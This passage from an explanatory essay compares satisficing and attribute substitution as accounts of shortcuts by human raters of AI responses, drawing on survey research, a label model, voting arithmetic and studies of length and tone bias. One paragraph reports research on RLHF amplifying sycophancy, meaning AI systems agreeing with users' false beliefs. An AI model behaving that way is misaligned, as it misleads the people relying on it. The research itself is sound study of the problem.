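The evidence was stronger for some signs of satisficing than for others. For each sign, Roberts and colleagues counted the articles with at least one significant effect in the direction Krosnick predicts and the articles with at least one in the opposite direction.

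| Sign | Form of satisficing | Articles | Effect as predicted | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-order effects | Weak | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Acquiescence | Weak | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | Strong | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Non-differentiation | Strong | 37 | 15 | 12 |

Response-order effects and "don't know" answers follow difficulty, ability and motivation fairly reliably, but acquiescence and non-differentiation do not. Many of the results for non-differentiation are significant in one direction or the other. Chance alone should produce few significant effects, so something real seems to be changing how uniformly people rate, but it does not consistently follow Krosnick's conditions. Only two articles test random answering, and only one tests endorsing the status quo.

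Researchers have also added signs of satisficing that Krosnick did not list. Results for choosing the middle of a rating scale fit the predictions fairly well, with 9 effects in the predicted direction and 2 in the opposite direction. Results for skipping questions (18 against 12) and interview pace (10 against 8) were much less consistent.

The prediction that the conditions multiply has less support. Of the 64 articles that measured more than one condition, 32 reported a significant interaction, where the effect of one condition depended on another. Some individual findings fit the prediction well. For example, web respondents who rush give more uniform ratings, and the increase is drastic among people with little education but more modest among the highly educated. Roberts and colleagues still think the shortage of interactions may challenge the theory, and they note that some authors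 may have looked for interactions and not reported finding none.

Part of the shortage may come from the choice of statistical model. In the invented example above, greater difficulty doubled the rate of uniform ratings among both able and less able respondents. That is an interaction in percentage points, because one group's rate rose by 8 points and the other's by 4, but not in ratios, because both rates doubled. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, nearly amounts to comparing ratios when the behavior is rare. So a study whose data fit Krosnick's equation exactly could still report no interaction.

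These totals call for some caution because they count significant results and ignore effect sizes, so a tiny difference in a huge survey counts as much as a large one. Journals also tend to favor positive findings, and roughly two in five articles were not explicitly guided by the theory. Classifying the articles took judgment too. When two of the reviewers independently coded whether an article had studied motivation, they agreed only 67% of the time (kappa = 0.35), and the first author then settled the differences.

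### Other causes for the same answers

The main criticism of satisficing research is that it rarely observes satisficing directly. Researchers usually infer a lack of effort from signs such as a run of identical ratings, but most of these signs have other possible causes.

Acquiescence has at least two possible explanations besides satisficing. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike contradicting anyone. Others defer to an interviewer or researcher who they think has higher status and believes the statement. Roberts and colleagues suggest that such differences in personality and culture may explain the inconsistent results for acquiescence.

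A respondent who answers "don't know" may be telling the truth. Krosnick and Alwin discuss a case in which two opinions about foreign governments were strongly related, but the relation vanished when researchers offered a no-opinion option. They concede that the satisficers could have been either the people who chose that option or the people who gave an opinion when it wasn't offered.

Researchers have also used rounded answers, such as "about 50" books read last year, as a sign of satisficing, because rounding seems to save effort. But Holbrook, Anand and colleagues (2014), in *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys*, conclude that for some questions rounding may reflect more careful thought and give better data. Someone who has tried to count may well realize that she can't give an exact figure. Response times raise the same doubt, because a shortcut should be quicker, but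 rounded and "don't know" answers have taken people longer on average than other answers.

Eye-tracking comes closer to observing the process. Eckman and colleagues cite studies showing that people who are allowed to tick several options on a list don't read every option. Trap questions also test attention directly, by catching people who haven't read the instructions. Only 6 of the 141 articles used trap questions, and 3 asked respondents how much effort they had made.

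### Do the signs belong together?

If a single tendency produced all the signs of satisficing, people who showed one sign would usually show the others, and the same conditions would bring them all out. The evidence for this is poor. The review found that conditions that reliably increase response-order effects have no consistent effect on non-differentiation. Researchers have also examined whether people with strong attitudes, such as those about issues that matter to them personally, are less prone to these effects in general. Different features of a strong attitude were related to different effects, and none was related to all of them, which suggests that several mental processes are at work.

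Krosnick and his co-authors can reasonably reply that the shortcut a respondent takes depends on the cues in the question. A respondent can't take the first option on a question that has only a scale, or say "don't know" where the form doesn't allow it. When two shortcuts are available, using one often rules out the other. Someone who answers "don't know" to every item in a list, for example, can't also give those items identical ratings. Weak correlations between the signs of satisficing are therefore compatible with a common cause, and a researcher who wants to find satisficers should look for any of several signs rather than expect them to appear together.

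This reply makes the theory harder to falsify. If a respondent may take any shortcut that the question allows, nearly any pattern of answers will count as satisficing after the fact. Gigerenzer made the same complaint about heuristics. Roberts and colleagues found a similar problem in their review of the literature. Researchers who get negative results usually conclude that respondents weren't satisficing in that survey, and seldom that the theory is wrong or incomplete. The review also found little interest in falsifying the theory or comparing it with alternatives.

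Krosnick, Narayan and Smith allow for other causes, claiming only that these response patterns occur "partly" because of shortcuts. A polite respondent may agree with most statements when she is fresh and with even more when she is tired. Politeness explains how much she agrees when fresh, and satisficing explains the increase. On this view, a run of identical ratings doesn't prove that one person is satisficing, but a rise in such runs when researchers make the task longer or harder is good evidence of satisficing. The argument works well for response-order effects and for the end of long questionnaires. It doesn't support the satisficing explanation of acquiescence or non-differentiation, because the studies that varied the conditions found inconsistent results.

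### Choice or habit?

The theory also leaves open how deliberate satisficing is. Krosnick writes that respondents "are likely to compromise their standards and expend less energy instead", which sounds like a decision. Roberts and colleagues note that very few of the articles they reviewed discuss what triggers satisficing or how much control people have over it. They add that research on judgment, including Kahneman's work on System 1 and System 2, suggests that many shortcuts are automatic. The usual signs of satisficing don't show whether it was deliberate, because a respondent who decided to stop at the first option and one who never thought to continue would give the same answer.

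### How much damage it does

Satisficing could be common and still do little harm. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) examined a survey on social and emotional learning answered by 409,721 American students in grades 2 to 12. Many students showed signs of satisficing, but it affected data quality less than the researchers had expected.

The harm probably depends on what a researcher wants to know. Krosnick and Alwin explain that when people give every item the same rating, the items appear more closely related than they are. The relation between those items and something measured on a different scale, such as education, may grow stronger, grow weaker or stay the same, depending on which rating the satisficing respondents choose and how it relates to what they really think.

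## How could one tell the two kinds of shortcut apart in preference labels?

Both theories can explain why the rater in the tax example chose the longer, wrong answer. She may have judged how expert it sounded instead of how accurate it was, or she may have stopped reading after finding no errors in the first two paragraphs. One label isn't enough to tell which happened, but many labels collected under different conditions sometimes are, because the theories differ on what should make the mistake more or less common.

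### Six predictions

Kahneman and Krosnick developed their theories for other tasks, so applying them to rating takes some extrapolation. The theories differ most clearly on motivation. Krosnick treats low motivation as a cause of satisficing, so a bonus for accurate labels should reduce shortcuts among raters who are able to do the work. A rater who substitutes an easier question believes she has already judged accuracy, so the bonus gives her little reason to start over. She may still check more, but Kahneman expects people to correct their intuitive judgments too little because they anchor on their first impression.

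Fatigue is less useful, because both theories predict that tired raters make more errors. Kahneman cites experiments in which people monitored their intuitions less well under time pressure, while doing a second task, or at the wrong time of day (evenings for morning people, for example). The kind of error is more informative. Tired raters who satisfice should guess more and favor whichever response they read first, while those who substitute should make the same mistake more often, such as choosing the longer answer.

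Response order should affect a rater who satisfices by accepting the first response that seems good enough. Attribute substitution gives no reason to expect an order effect, because a response is equally long and confident on either side of the screen.

A rater's knowledge should help under both theories. If a tax accountant sees at once that B is wrong, she has no need to substitute an easier question. But knowledge that doesn't come to mind unprompted may not help, as with the students who ranked Tom W.'s likely fields. In a version of the Linda problem that asked people to compare only the two bank-teller descriptions, Kahneman reports that errors fell dramatically among people with statistical training and stayed common among those without it. Knowledge also makes a careful answer easier for a satisficing rater, but an expert who doesn't care can still choose arbitrarily.

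A request for effort, such as "Please read both responses carefully", should reduce satisficing, at least for a while. It should do little about substitution, because the rater thinks she has read carefully. A warning about a specific cue, such as "Longer answers are not always more accurate", may help a rater who substitutes, although many people kept their wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle after a much blunter warning. A rater who wants to save effort may respond to the warning about length by judging on tone instead.

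The last difference is whether raters make the same mistakes. The properties that Kahneman lists as easy to judge, such as size and how good something feels, are easy for almost everyone, so different raters should substitute in the same direction. Satisficing often produces errors that raters don't share, because guesses vary from rater to rater and a preference for the first response cancels out if the software randomizes the order. But satisficing can also produce shared errors. If response B's mistake is in its last paragraph, everyone who stops reading early will miss it.

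| What changes | Attribute substitution predicts | Satisficing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher motivation | Little improvement | Fewer shortcuts, if the rater is able to do the task |
| Fatigue | More errors toward the same cue | More errors of several kinds, including guesses |
| Option order | No effect | An advantage for the response read first, larger on hard pairs and late in a session |
| Knowledge of the subject | Large improvement if the relevant fact comes to mind unprompted, otherwise little | Fewer shortcuts, though unmotivated experts still take them |
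| A warning | Little effect from a general reminder, partial improvement from naming the cue | Improvement from a general reminder, a possible switch to another shortcut after naming the cue |
| Errors across raters | Mostly shared | Guesses and order effects not shared, other errors shared if the easiest way out is the same for everyone |

Satisficing also predicts that raters, like survey respondents, will avoid options that create extra work. Substitution makes no prediction about this. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) proposes that people will correct a pre-filled label less often when correcting it takes more work. Similarly, a rating screen that asks for a written justification only after "much better" should get fewer "much better" labels.

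### A model of the label

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model makes these predictions measurable. Let *q* be the quality of a response on the target attribute, *c* a cue such as its length in hundreds of words, and *s* equal to 1 if A appears first and −1 if B does. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_q (q_A - q_B) + \beta_c (c_A - c_B) + \beta_p s$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is 0 at 50% and positive when A is more likely to be chosen. The coefficients are the weights the rater puts on quality, the cue and position. The standard model leaves out the cue and position. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting for order effects in AI judges, traces the idea of adding position to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

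Attribute substitution implies a large β<sub>c</sub>, a small β<sub>q</sub>, and a β<sub>p</sub> near zero. Satisficing implies a small β<sub>q</sub> and, for raters who take the first acceptable response, a large β<sub>p</sub>. When effort rises, satisficing raters should put more weight on quality and less on position, and less on the cue if they were using it to save work. For substituting raters, β<sub>c</sub> should stay about the same. It could even rise, because a rater who tries harder to tell which answer sounds more expert will notice more of B's details.

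Suppose that in the tax pair A is ahead by 2 units of quality and B is 300 words longer. Three invented raters would behave as follows:

| Rater | β<sub>q</sub> | β<sub>c</sub> | β<sub>p</sub> | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when B is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Substituting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 29% | 29% |
| Satisficing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 71% | 43% |

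For the substituting rater, the log-odds are 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.9, which gives 29%. Reversing the order doesn't change this figure, but it lowers A's probability by 28 percentage points for the satisficing rater.

Comparing raters by the size of one coefficient can mislead, because each coefficient is measured relative to the randomness in a rater's choices. If a rater starts guessing on half the pairs, all her coefficients shrink, even though she favors length as much as before on the rest. The ratio β<sub>c</sub>/β<sub>q</sub> is a better guide because guessing leaves it roughly unchanged. It gives the amount of quality that an extra hundred words can make up for, and is 0.1 for the careful rater and about 1.7 for the substituting one.

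To estimate the model, researchers can easily vary position by showing the same pair to different raters in both orders. They also need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters, such as an expert's check. As in the Tom W. study, the materials have to separate the cue (here, length) from the target (quality), so researchers need pairs in which the longer answer is worse, or pairs made by padding a response without changing its claims.

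Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of this family to about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where members of the public, not paid raters, compare answers from two anonymous AI systems. An answer one standard deviation longer (a typical difference in length) had 8.3% higher odds of winning, a β<sub>c</sub> of about 0.08. The model has a term for each AI system but no measure of the quality of each answer, so some of that 8.3% may be quality. The estimates also depend on which other cues are in the model. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.4% when the model included only formatting, and by 11.0% once they added length and vocabulary. The response labeled A won 49.94% of the time, but Zilinskas and colleagues note that this is consistent with how the data release was balanced, so it is weak evidence that voters ignore position.

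Researchers can also let the weight on the cue vary from rater to rater. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents a statistical framework for checking AI graders, does this for length by estimating an average bias across graders and a separate bias for each one. Among human raters, substitution would probably produce a large average bias with little spread, while satisficing would probably produce a wide spread because it depends on each person's ability and motivation. This analysis requires knowing who gave each label, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that preference datasets often include timestamps without reliably identifying raters. Records of workload, breaks and time on task are usually missing too.

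### When voting makes things worse

Merging several labels for each pair helps only if the raters' errors differ. Suppose deliberate judgment is right 85% of the time and 60% of labels are shortcuts. If the shortcuts are coin flips, one rater is right with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.34 + 0.30 = 0.64$$

If every shortcut follows a cue that favors the wrong answer, the second term disappears and she is right only 34% of the time. With five independent raters, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

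$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For *p* = 0.64 this is 0.340 + 0.302 + 0.107, or about 75%. For *p* = 0.34 it is 0.171 + 0.044 + 0.005, or about 22%. So voting recovers much of the accuracy lost to coin flips, but lowers accuracy further when raters share an error. In this example, the majority becomes less accurate than a single rater once more than about 41% of labels follow the misleading cue, because *p* then drops below one half.

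Suppose the longer answer is the right one in half of the pairs. A rater who follows length in 60% of her labels is then right on 94% of the pairs where the longer answer is correct and 34% of the others. Her average is 64%, the same as the coin-flipper's, but a majority of five such raters is right on about 61% of pairs instead of 75%. Two of them also agree with each other about 72% of the time, compared with 54% for two coin-flippers. A developer who goes by agreement would therefore prefer the raters who follow length, although they are no more accurate individually and worse as a group. With a few hundred pairs whose correct answers are known, a researcher could test for a shared cue by checking whether majorities beat individuals by as much as they would if raters' errors were independent.

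Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about raters' state while working. They argue that the effect of strain averages out if it pushes labels in random directions, but not if it persistently pushes them in one direction, even when the raters are independent. Raters who share working conditions may also make correlated errors, so five of their labels would contain less information than five independent ones. This is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. But it weakens the last row of the table, since tired raters on the same shift could share errors without any substitution.

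Shared errors also do more harm once training begins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of AI systems to agree with users' false beliefs, but its basic results hold for any trait. When training pushes only lightly toward high reward, a trait becomes more common if responses that have it earn more reward on average than responses that lack it. The change is small if the model almost always or almost never showed the trait before training. A preference for length that raters share creates this kind of gap in reward.

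### Swapping labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how random label errors affect a reward model, and also ran an experiment on raters who failed to notice switched choices. Wu took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on each version and tested them on 8,552 further pairs with their original labels.

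The main outcome was the margin, the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halves it for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score, fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%.

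The label model explains the gap between the two measures. If 75% of raters would choose A, swapping a random 20% of labels reduces A's share to 65%. A's lead in log-odds falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still wins, and accuracy depends only on which response wins. For such a pair, the log-odds lead halves when about 23% of labels are swapped, which is between Wu's two figures.

The same arithmetic applies to coin flips. A coin flip agrees with the label it replaces half the time, so replacing 60% of labels with coin flips is equivalent to swapping 30% of them. The coin-flipping raters in the voting example would therefore lower accuracy by about 4.5 points, which a developer could easily miss.

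Wu also swapped 30% of labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa picked a different winner from the clean model on 40% of test pairs after the close-pair swaps, compared with 23% after the clear-pair swaps. Both theories expect shortcuts mostly on close pairs, which are the hardest to judge, so the random swaps probably understate the damage. But the selective swaps reverse every label in the group, which is more like all raters following a misleading cue on hard pairs than like guessing.

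One of Wu's findings complicates the search for substitution. Even with clean labels, a response's length and its reward had a correlation of 0.16. It rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, and at 50%, where the labels contained no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. So a reward model can learn to favor long answers even if no raters favor them. Researchers who find that a reward model favors length still have to check the labels before drawing conclusions about the raters.

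Wu had each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a model trained on clean labels. With half the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Developers' reward models are usually much larger than these two and may tolerate more errors. The dataset's creators also agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, so the swaps added errors to those already in the labels.

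### Rival explanations

If β<sub>c</sub> for length is large and doesn't change when raters try harder, that fits attribute substitution, but it also fits three accounts in which the rater is answering the right question.

A rater may simply like long answers, in which case the effect of length should depend on the question. A researcher can ask one group which answer they would rather receive and another group which is more accurate. If length affects only the first group's choices, it reflects a taste. Substitution predicts that length will matter about as much for both questions, just as judgments of resemblance and likelihood nearly matched for Tom W. A rater with a taste for length should also be able to say that the shorter answer is more accurate and that she still prefers the longer one. This test assumes that tastes are fairly stable, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute because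 people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context.

A rater who favors longer answers may instead be using a cue that works. If the longer answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs, a rater who can't judge tax law does best by always choosing it. A rater whose own judgment is right 85% of the time should trust that judgment when the two conflict, because its odds of being right (about 5.7 to 1) are higher than the odds for length (about 2.3 to 1). If raters use the cue sensibly, the weight they give length should therefore follow how well it predicts accuracy in the pairs at hand, be small for experts, and fall after feedback on a batch in which long answers are usually worse. Raters engaged in attribute substitution have no such reason to adjust.

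The Compar:IA votes give this account some support. Length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% per standard deviation among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if extra length helps mainly when an answer is incomplete. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings of AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Controlling for all the features they had measured lowered the correlation from 0.717 to 0.635, whereas it should have risen if length and formatting only misled voters. The comparison covered only 38 systems, and controlling for formatting alone made no statistically clear difference. The researchers conclude that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed.

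The remaining possibility is that she counted true statements, since people interpret identical questions in different ways, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. In that case, a definition should correct her choice without extra effort on her part. If the instructions say that "more accurate" means "contains fewer false statements", a rater who had counted true statements will switch to A, provided she has spotted the error. A rater who was judging tone will agree with the definition and may well choose B again.

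### Where the labels cannot decide

The two theories are hardest to tell apart when the cue is also the option that takes the least effort. One rater may choose the longer answer because she thinks it is more accurate, and another because she wants to get to the next pair, but their labels will be identical. Paying them more should separate them, but the result is often ambiguous. If nothing changes, the raters may be substituting, the bonus may be too small, or they may not know enough to do better. If length loses some of its influence, they may have been satisficing, or they may have been substituting and started to monitor their judgments slightly better. Only a large improvement from effort alone clearly favors satisficing.

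The two kinds of shortcut are harder to tell apart when raters lack knowledge. A rater who knows nothing about gift tax and can't look it up can't make a careful judgment even if she tries, so neither a bonus nor a reminder will show how she would have judged without the shortcut. Researchers need pairs that raters can judge correctly when they try.

Practice can turn satisficing into substitution. Kahneman warns that experiments with many trials encourage people to adopt simple strategies and apply them mechanically, and he recommends giving different versions of a problem to different people instead. A rating job also has many trials. A rater may knowingly choose the longer answer to save time on her tenth pair, and no longer notice she is doing so by her three-hundredth. Her labels would then fit satisficing at first and substitution later, even though she followed the same rule throughout.

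Even position isn't a perfect sign of satisficing. Wu describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. A rater who favors one side of the screen in the same way would have a large β<sub>p</sub>, which would count toward satisficing in the label model, even if she had read every word and believed she was judging the answers.

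## Do raters answer an easier question without noticing?

If raters answer an easier question, a feature such as tone should change their judgments of accuracy even when that feature is unrelated to accuracy. Most studies of raters can't show whether this happens, because they measure liking, have no independent check on accuracy, or use responses in which tone and accuracy don't conflict. An older study comes closest to avoiding all three problems.

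### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They varied the style by adding an instruction that the raters never saw. The instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; to use simple language; or to use complex language. A baseline version had no added instruction. This produced 1,500 responses.

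Separate groups of raters judged the responses. The error group marked whether each response contained particular errors, including factual ones, and was instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each response was. Because the hidden instructions might change how many errors the models made, Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 responses themselves. They excluded refusals, which rose from 3.5% at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction.

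| Version | Raters marked a factual error | Hosking and colleagues marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. Hosking and colleagues found the fewest errors in the cautious responses, probably because these were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters marked the most errors there. The raters' error rate was more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious responses but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

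Attribute substitution predicts this pattern, and the evidence is better than a correlation between tone and ratings because Hosking and colleagues changed the tone themselves. Tone and accuracy also conflicted, much as resemblance and base rates did for Tom W. The researchers' column is the weaker one. If they spread their 300 checks evenly, each version would have had about 60, and the gap between the baseline and assertive versions would amount to two or three responses. They also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate.

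Satisficing probably explains why raters did so little fact-checking. Even at baseline, they marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, so most of them can't have checked much. The error group earned £0.60 per pair at a median rate above £13 an hour, which means that the typical rater spent less than three minutes on two responses and a list of possible errors. But satisficing alone doesn't explain the difference between the versions, because a rater who clicks "no error" by default would do so equally often for cautious and assertive responses. The likeliest explanation for that difference is attribute substitution, with raters judging accuracy by tone instead of checking the facts.

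Hedging is a reasonable clue to a human speaker's accuracy, since people who hedge are often less sure of their facts. The raters had no way to know that a hidden instruction produced the hedging here, so the result doesn't show that they were foolish to use tone. It also doesn't show whether they noticed they were using it, because nobody asked them.

Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to impress raters in the same way, but for factual errors it didn't. Raters marked errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%. If anything, raters underestimated how much more accurate the complex responses were. Complexity is about as easy to see as confidence, so the theory alone could not have predicted which of the two would affect judgments of accuracy.

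The repetition labels fit careless reading better than attribute substitution. In the assertive responses, raters marked repetition 1.2% of the time and the researchers 10.5%. In the complex responses, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Kahneman and Frederick expect substitution only when the target attribute is hard to access, but anyone who reads to the end can see that a list repeats itself.

Across all versions, one group's ratings of a response's assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with another group's ratings of its quality. Complexity and quality correlated at 0.53. As in the Tom W. study, different people answered each question, but these correlations are weaker evidence of substitution. Raters in the quality group were instructed to score how happy they would be to receive the response, so someone who likes a confident tone could score a confident response higher and still answer truthfully.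 Good responses may also sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether assertiveness influences quality scores or the reverse.

### Length

Most of the early evidence on length came from trained models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on three preference datasets and concluded that RLHF relies "to a surprising extent" on making responses longer. They attribute much of this weakness to the reward models, which they think learn simple features too readily. Wu's label-swapping experiment supports this view, because a reward model came to favor length even when its labels contained no information. To find out what raters reward, researchers have to analyze the raters' own scores.

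Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with a public dataset called PRISM. For that dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited paid participants born in 75 countries to talk with 21 AI models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening request, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay under about 50 words, partly so that length would not distort the ratings.

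Length influenced participants' scores anyway. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each of 29,347 responses, including length, lists and headings, and similarity to the request. They then compared responses to the same request, controlling for the model and the response's position on the screen. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature. Relevance to the request added 3.69 points and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusal language lowered the score by 2.14. In later turns, when participants compared two responses from the same model, length still added 1.84 points.

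These effects are modest, and most of what made participants prefer one response to another was something other than the twelve features. Participants typically spread their scores for one request over 52 points, and the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in length was about a tenth of that range. Adding all twelve features raised the share of variation the analysis explained from 19.5% to 25.6%.

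It is also doubtful that the length effect reflects substitution. Participants rated how good a response was, and a fuller response may well be better, particularly when the models were told to stop at 50 words. Length also mattered more when the participant had written a longer request and when the topic was controversial, and in both cases a one-sentence answer is more likely to leave something out. In the Compar:IA votes, extra length similarly helped most among short answers.

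A second analysis comes closer to testing substitution because participants rated a named quality. After each conversation, they rated the response they had liked best on seven qualities, including being "factual and informative". Length was the strongest correlate of that rating, at 0.09 standard deviations per standard deviation of length, and 0.16 in an alternative version of the analysis. The density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues had designed to track factual content, had almost no relation to the rating (0.01 or less). This fits substitution, which predicts that raters will read length as a sign of factuality, but longer responses usually do contain more information, and the item asked about information as well as facts. Chen and colleagues had no independent check on whether the responses were true, so they couldn't tell whether length misled anyone.

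How much people differ in their preference for longer responses should also help answer this question. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each participant spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would favor the shorter response, other things being equal. Participants therefore share a tendency, as substitution predicts, but they also differ widely, which fits taste or differing effort better.

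### What people say they value

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people reward what they say they care about. Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of the same seven qualities, including factuality, fluency, creativity and safety. A person who puts factuality first should give factual responses extra credit. If she judges everything by some easy attribute instead, her stated priorities should barely affect her ratings.

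The answer depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used text features, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality and the number of cautionary phrases for safety. People who valued a quality more gave its feature only 0.09 points more weight on average (standard error 0.08), so there may be no effect. They then measured how other participants had rated each model on each quality. On that measure, people who valued a quality favored the models that others rated as strong on it, by 0.93 points (standard error 0.23). This effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong quality.

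This counts against the idea that raters ignore the qualities they name and judge every response by one easy attribute. It doesn't rule out a weaker kind of substitution. Suppose nearly everyone takes confident, detailed writing as a sign of factuality. A person who values factuality will then favor the models that others consider factual, and her priorities will match her ratings, even though all of them may be wrong about which models get the facts right. Other people's perceptions can therefore show that raters use a word the same way without showing that they apply it correctly.

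The results also call for caution because participants rated the seven qualities only for the response they liked best in each conversation, so the ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues planned the analysis of other people's perceptions as a secondary check, and they added the comparison between the two measures after writing their plan.

### When ratings of different qualities move together

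Some projects ask raters to score several qualities separately, hoping that the accuracy score will reflect accuracy. But the scores tend to rise and fall together. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were strongly related in PRISM. Chen and colleagues averaged participants' ratings of each of the 21 models and found a mean pairwise correlation of 0.92 among the seven qualities.

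That correlation is weaker evidence against the raters than it looks, because good models tend to be good at many things, and averaging over many people removes the individual quirks that would lower it. It is still unclear how much of the shared variation comes from the responses and how much from the raters.

Both theories offer a reason why raters would add to it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the halo effect in 1977 as the influence of an overall evaluation on judgments of particular attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that this influence can persist even when people have enough evidence to judge each attribute separately. The halo effect is a kind of attribute substitution in which the overall impression is the heuristic attribute for everything else. In non-differentiation, a form of satisficing, the rater reuses the same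 rating and doesn't need an overall impression.

A simple model shows why correlations can't tell these apart. Let the score that rater *i* gives response *j* on quality *k* be

$$R_{ijk} = u_i + h\,G_{ij} + q_{jk} + e_{ijk}$$

where $u_i$ is the point on the scale that the rater habitually uses, $G_{ij}$ is her overall impression of the response, *h* is how strongly that impression colors each score, $q_{jk}$ is how good the response really is on that quality, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise. Suppose that real quality and noise together have a variance of 1 and are unrelated from one quality to the next. If there is no halo, but raters' habitual points have a variance of 2, the correlation between any two qualities is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. If all raters share the same habitual point, but the halo term has a variance of 2, the correlation is again 0.67.

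A researcher can separate these two cases by taking the difference between one rater's scores for two responses. The habitual point cancels out, so the correlation between the differences falls to 0 in the case without a halo and stays at 0.67 in the case with one. The correlations Kirk and colleagues published for PRISM use each participant's average over all her conversations, which leaves the habitual point in, so a participant who always drags every slider to the right raises them whatever she thinks of the responses.

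The PRISM participants seem to have distinguished between qualities to some extent. Their average rating of the best-liked response ranged from 63.7 for creativity to 85.1 for safety. Only 33 of 1,396 people (2.4%) gave all seven qualities the same importance before they started, compared with the almost 10% who rated thirteen qualities in a child identically. But exact ties are much less likely on a 100-point slider than on a short list of options, so this comparison exaggerates how well the PRISM participants distinguished between qualities.

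Participants' reasons for choosing a response were specific too. Their ratings of how far each quality had influenced their choice followed their view of the response on that quality, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.58. Their views on the other six qualities added almost nothing (0.00 to 0.07).

Differences within raters can't always distinguish a halo from satisficing. A hurried rater might pick a new point on the scale for each response and repeat it for every quality, which would look exactly like a strong halo. Separating these cases takes an experiment. In the usual test for a halo, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* adapts for AI systems, the judge evaluates one attribute, either alone or with a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute added. If the added description shifts the evaluation, there is a halo. For raters, a researcher could put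 spelling mistakes into a response and ask about both spelling and accuracy. With a halo, the spelling score should fall a lot and the accuracy score a little. A rater who repeats one number should lower both by the same amount or leave both unchanged.

Having a different group of raters score each quality would also help. No rater would have an earlier score to copy, but each would still form an overall impression while reading.

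Hosking and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the spelling one, although they meant it as an attention check. They paired some responses with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the misplaced response lower for relevance over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and contradictions in the misplaced responses, even though being off topic doesn't make a text less true or more self-contradictory. The instructions had told raters to judge factual errors regardless of the request.

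Repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse marks. A non-differentiating rater has no reason to penalize some qualities and spare others, so a halo effect fits better. The halo effect also seems to affect the judgments that take the most work. Checking a fact or finding a contradiction is slow, whereas a refusal is obvious, and raters agreed far more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kahneman and Frederick's accessibility condition predicts this pattern, although Hosking and colleagues did not set out to test it.

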